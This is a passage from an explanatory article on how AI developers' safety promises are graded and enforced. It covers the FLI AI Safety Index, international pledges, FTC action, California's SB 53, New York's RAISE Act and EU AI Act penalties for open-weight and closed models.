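The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked independent experts to grade seven companies in its AI Safety Index of July 2025. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. The three companies best known for publishing weights got the lowest, with a D for Meta and an F each for Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek. The index covers safety practices in general, including some a company never promised to follow, and gives credit for disclosure. The low grades are therefore better evidence of how little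 these developers had published about safety than of broken promises.

Open release makes one kind of promise easier to check. Anyone with enough computing power can retrain gpt-oss and test OpenAI's conclusions, which outsiders can rarely do with a closed model. But if they found that OpenAI had been wrong, the weights would already be on thousands of computers.

### What happens to a company that breaks a promise?

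Most promises depend on a company's wish to protect its reputation. Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures" (quoted in Tech Monitor).

The most recent international pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, is no stricter. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it in November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, they agreed to share warnings about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so it would be hard to show that a signatory had broken it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta both publish weights, and many of the most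 popular open models come from China.

Consumer protection law can give a voluntary promise some legal force. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against companies that deceive the public. They might have a case against Alder if it falsely announced that it had tested Heron as an attacker would. The wording of the promise matters, because it is much harder to prove that Moonshot did not "aim" to limit its model's hacking ability than to prove that a test never took place.

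California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, goes further. Its strictest rules apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a summary of their risk assessments with each new model of that size. Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, without having to show that anyone relied on the promise.

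But each company still writes its own framework. A developer that promised to test only the unmodified model could obey the law by doing only that, while one with a stricter framework could be fined for missing one of its own targets. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Heron is far below the size threshold, so Alder would not need a framework.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, will impose similar duties from January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under California's law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

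The EU has the strongest rules because the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk, including open ones, to assess and reduce that risk. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework, set risk levels in advance and send their assessments to the European Commission. They also agree to protect a model's weights from theft until they delete the weights or make them public. OpenAI signed the Code. Meta refused, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

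The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer can withdraw a closed model by switching off a server, but withdrawing an open-weight model would not remove the copies that people have already downloaded.
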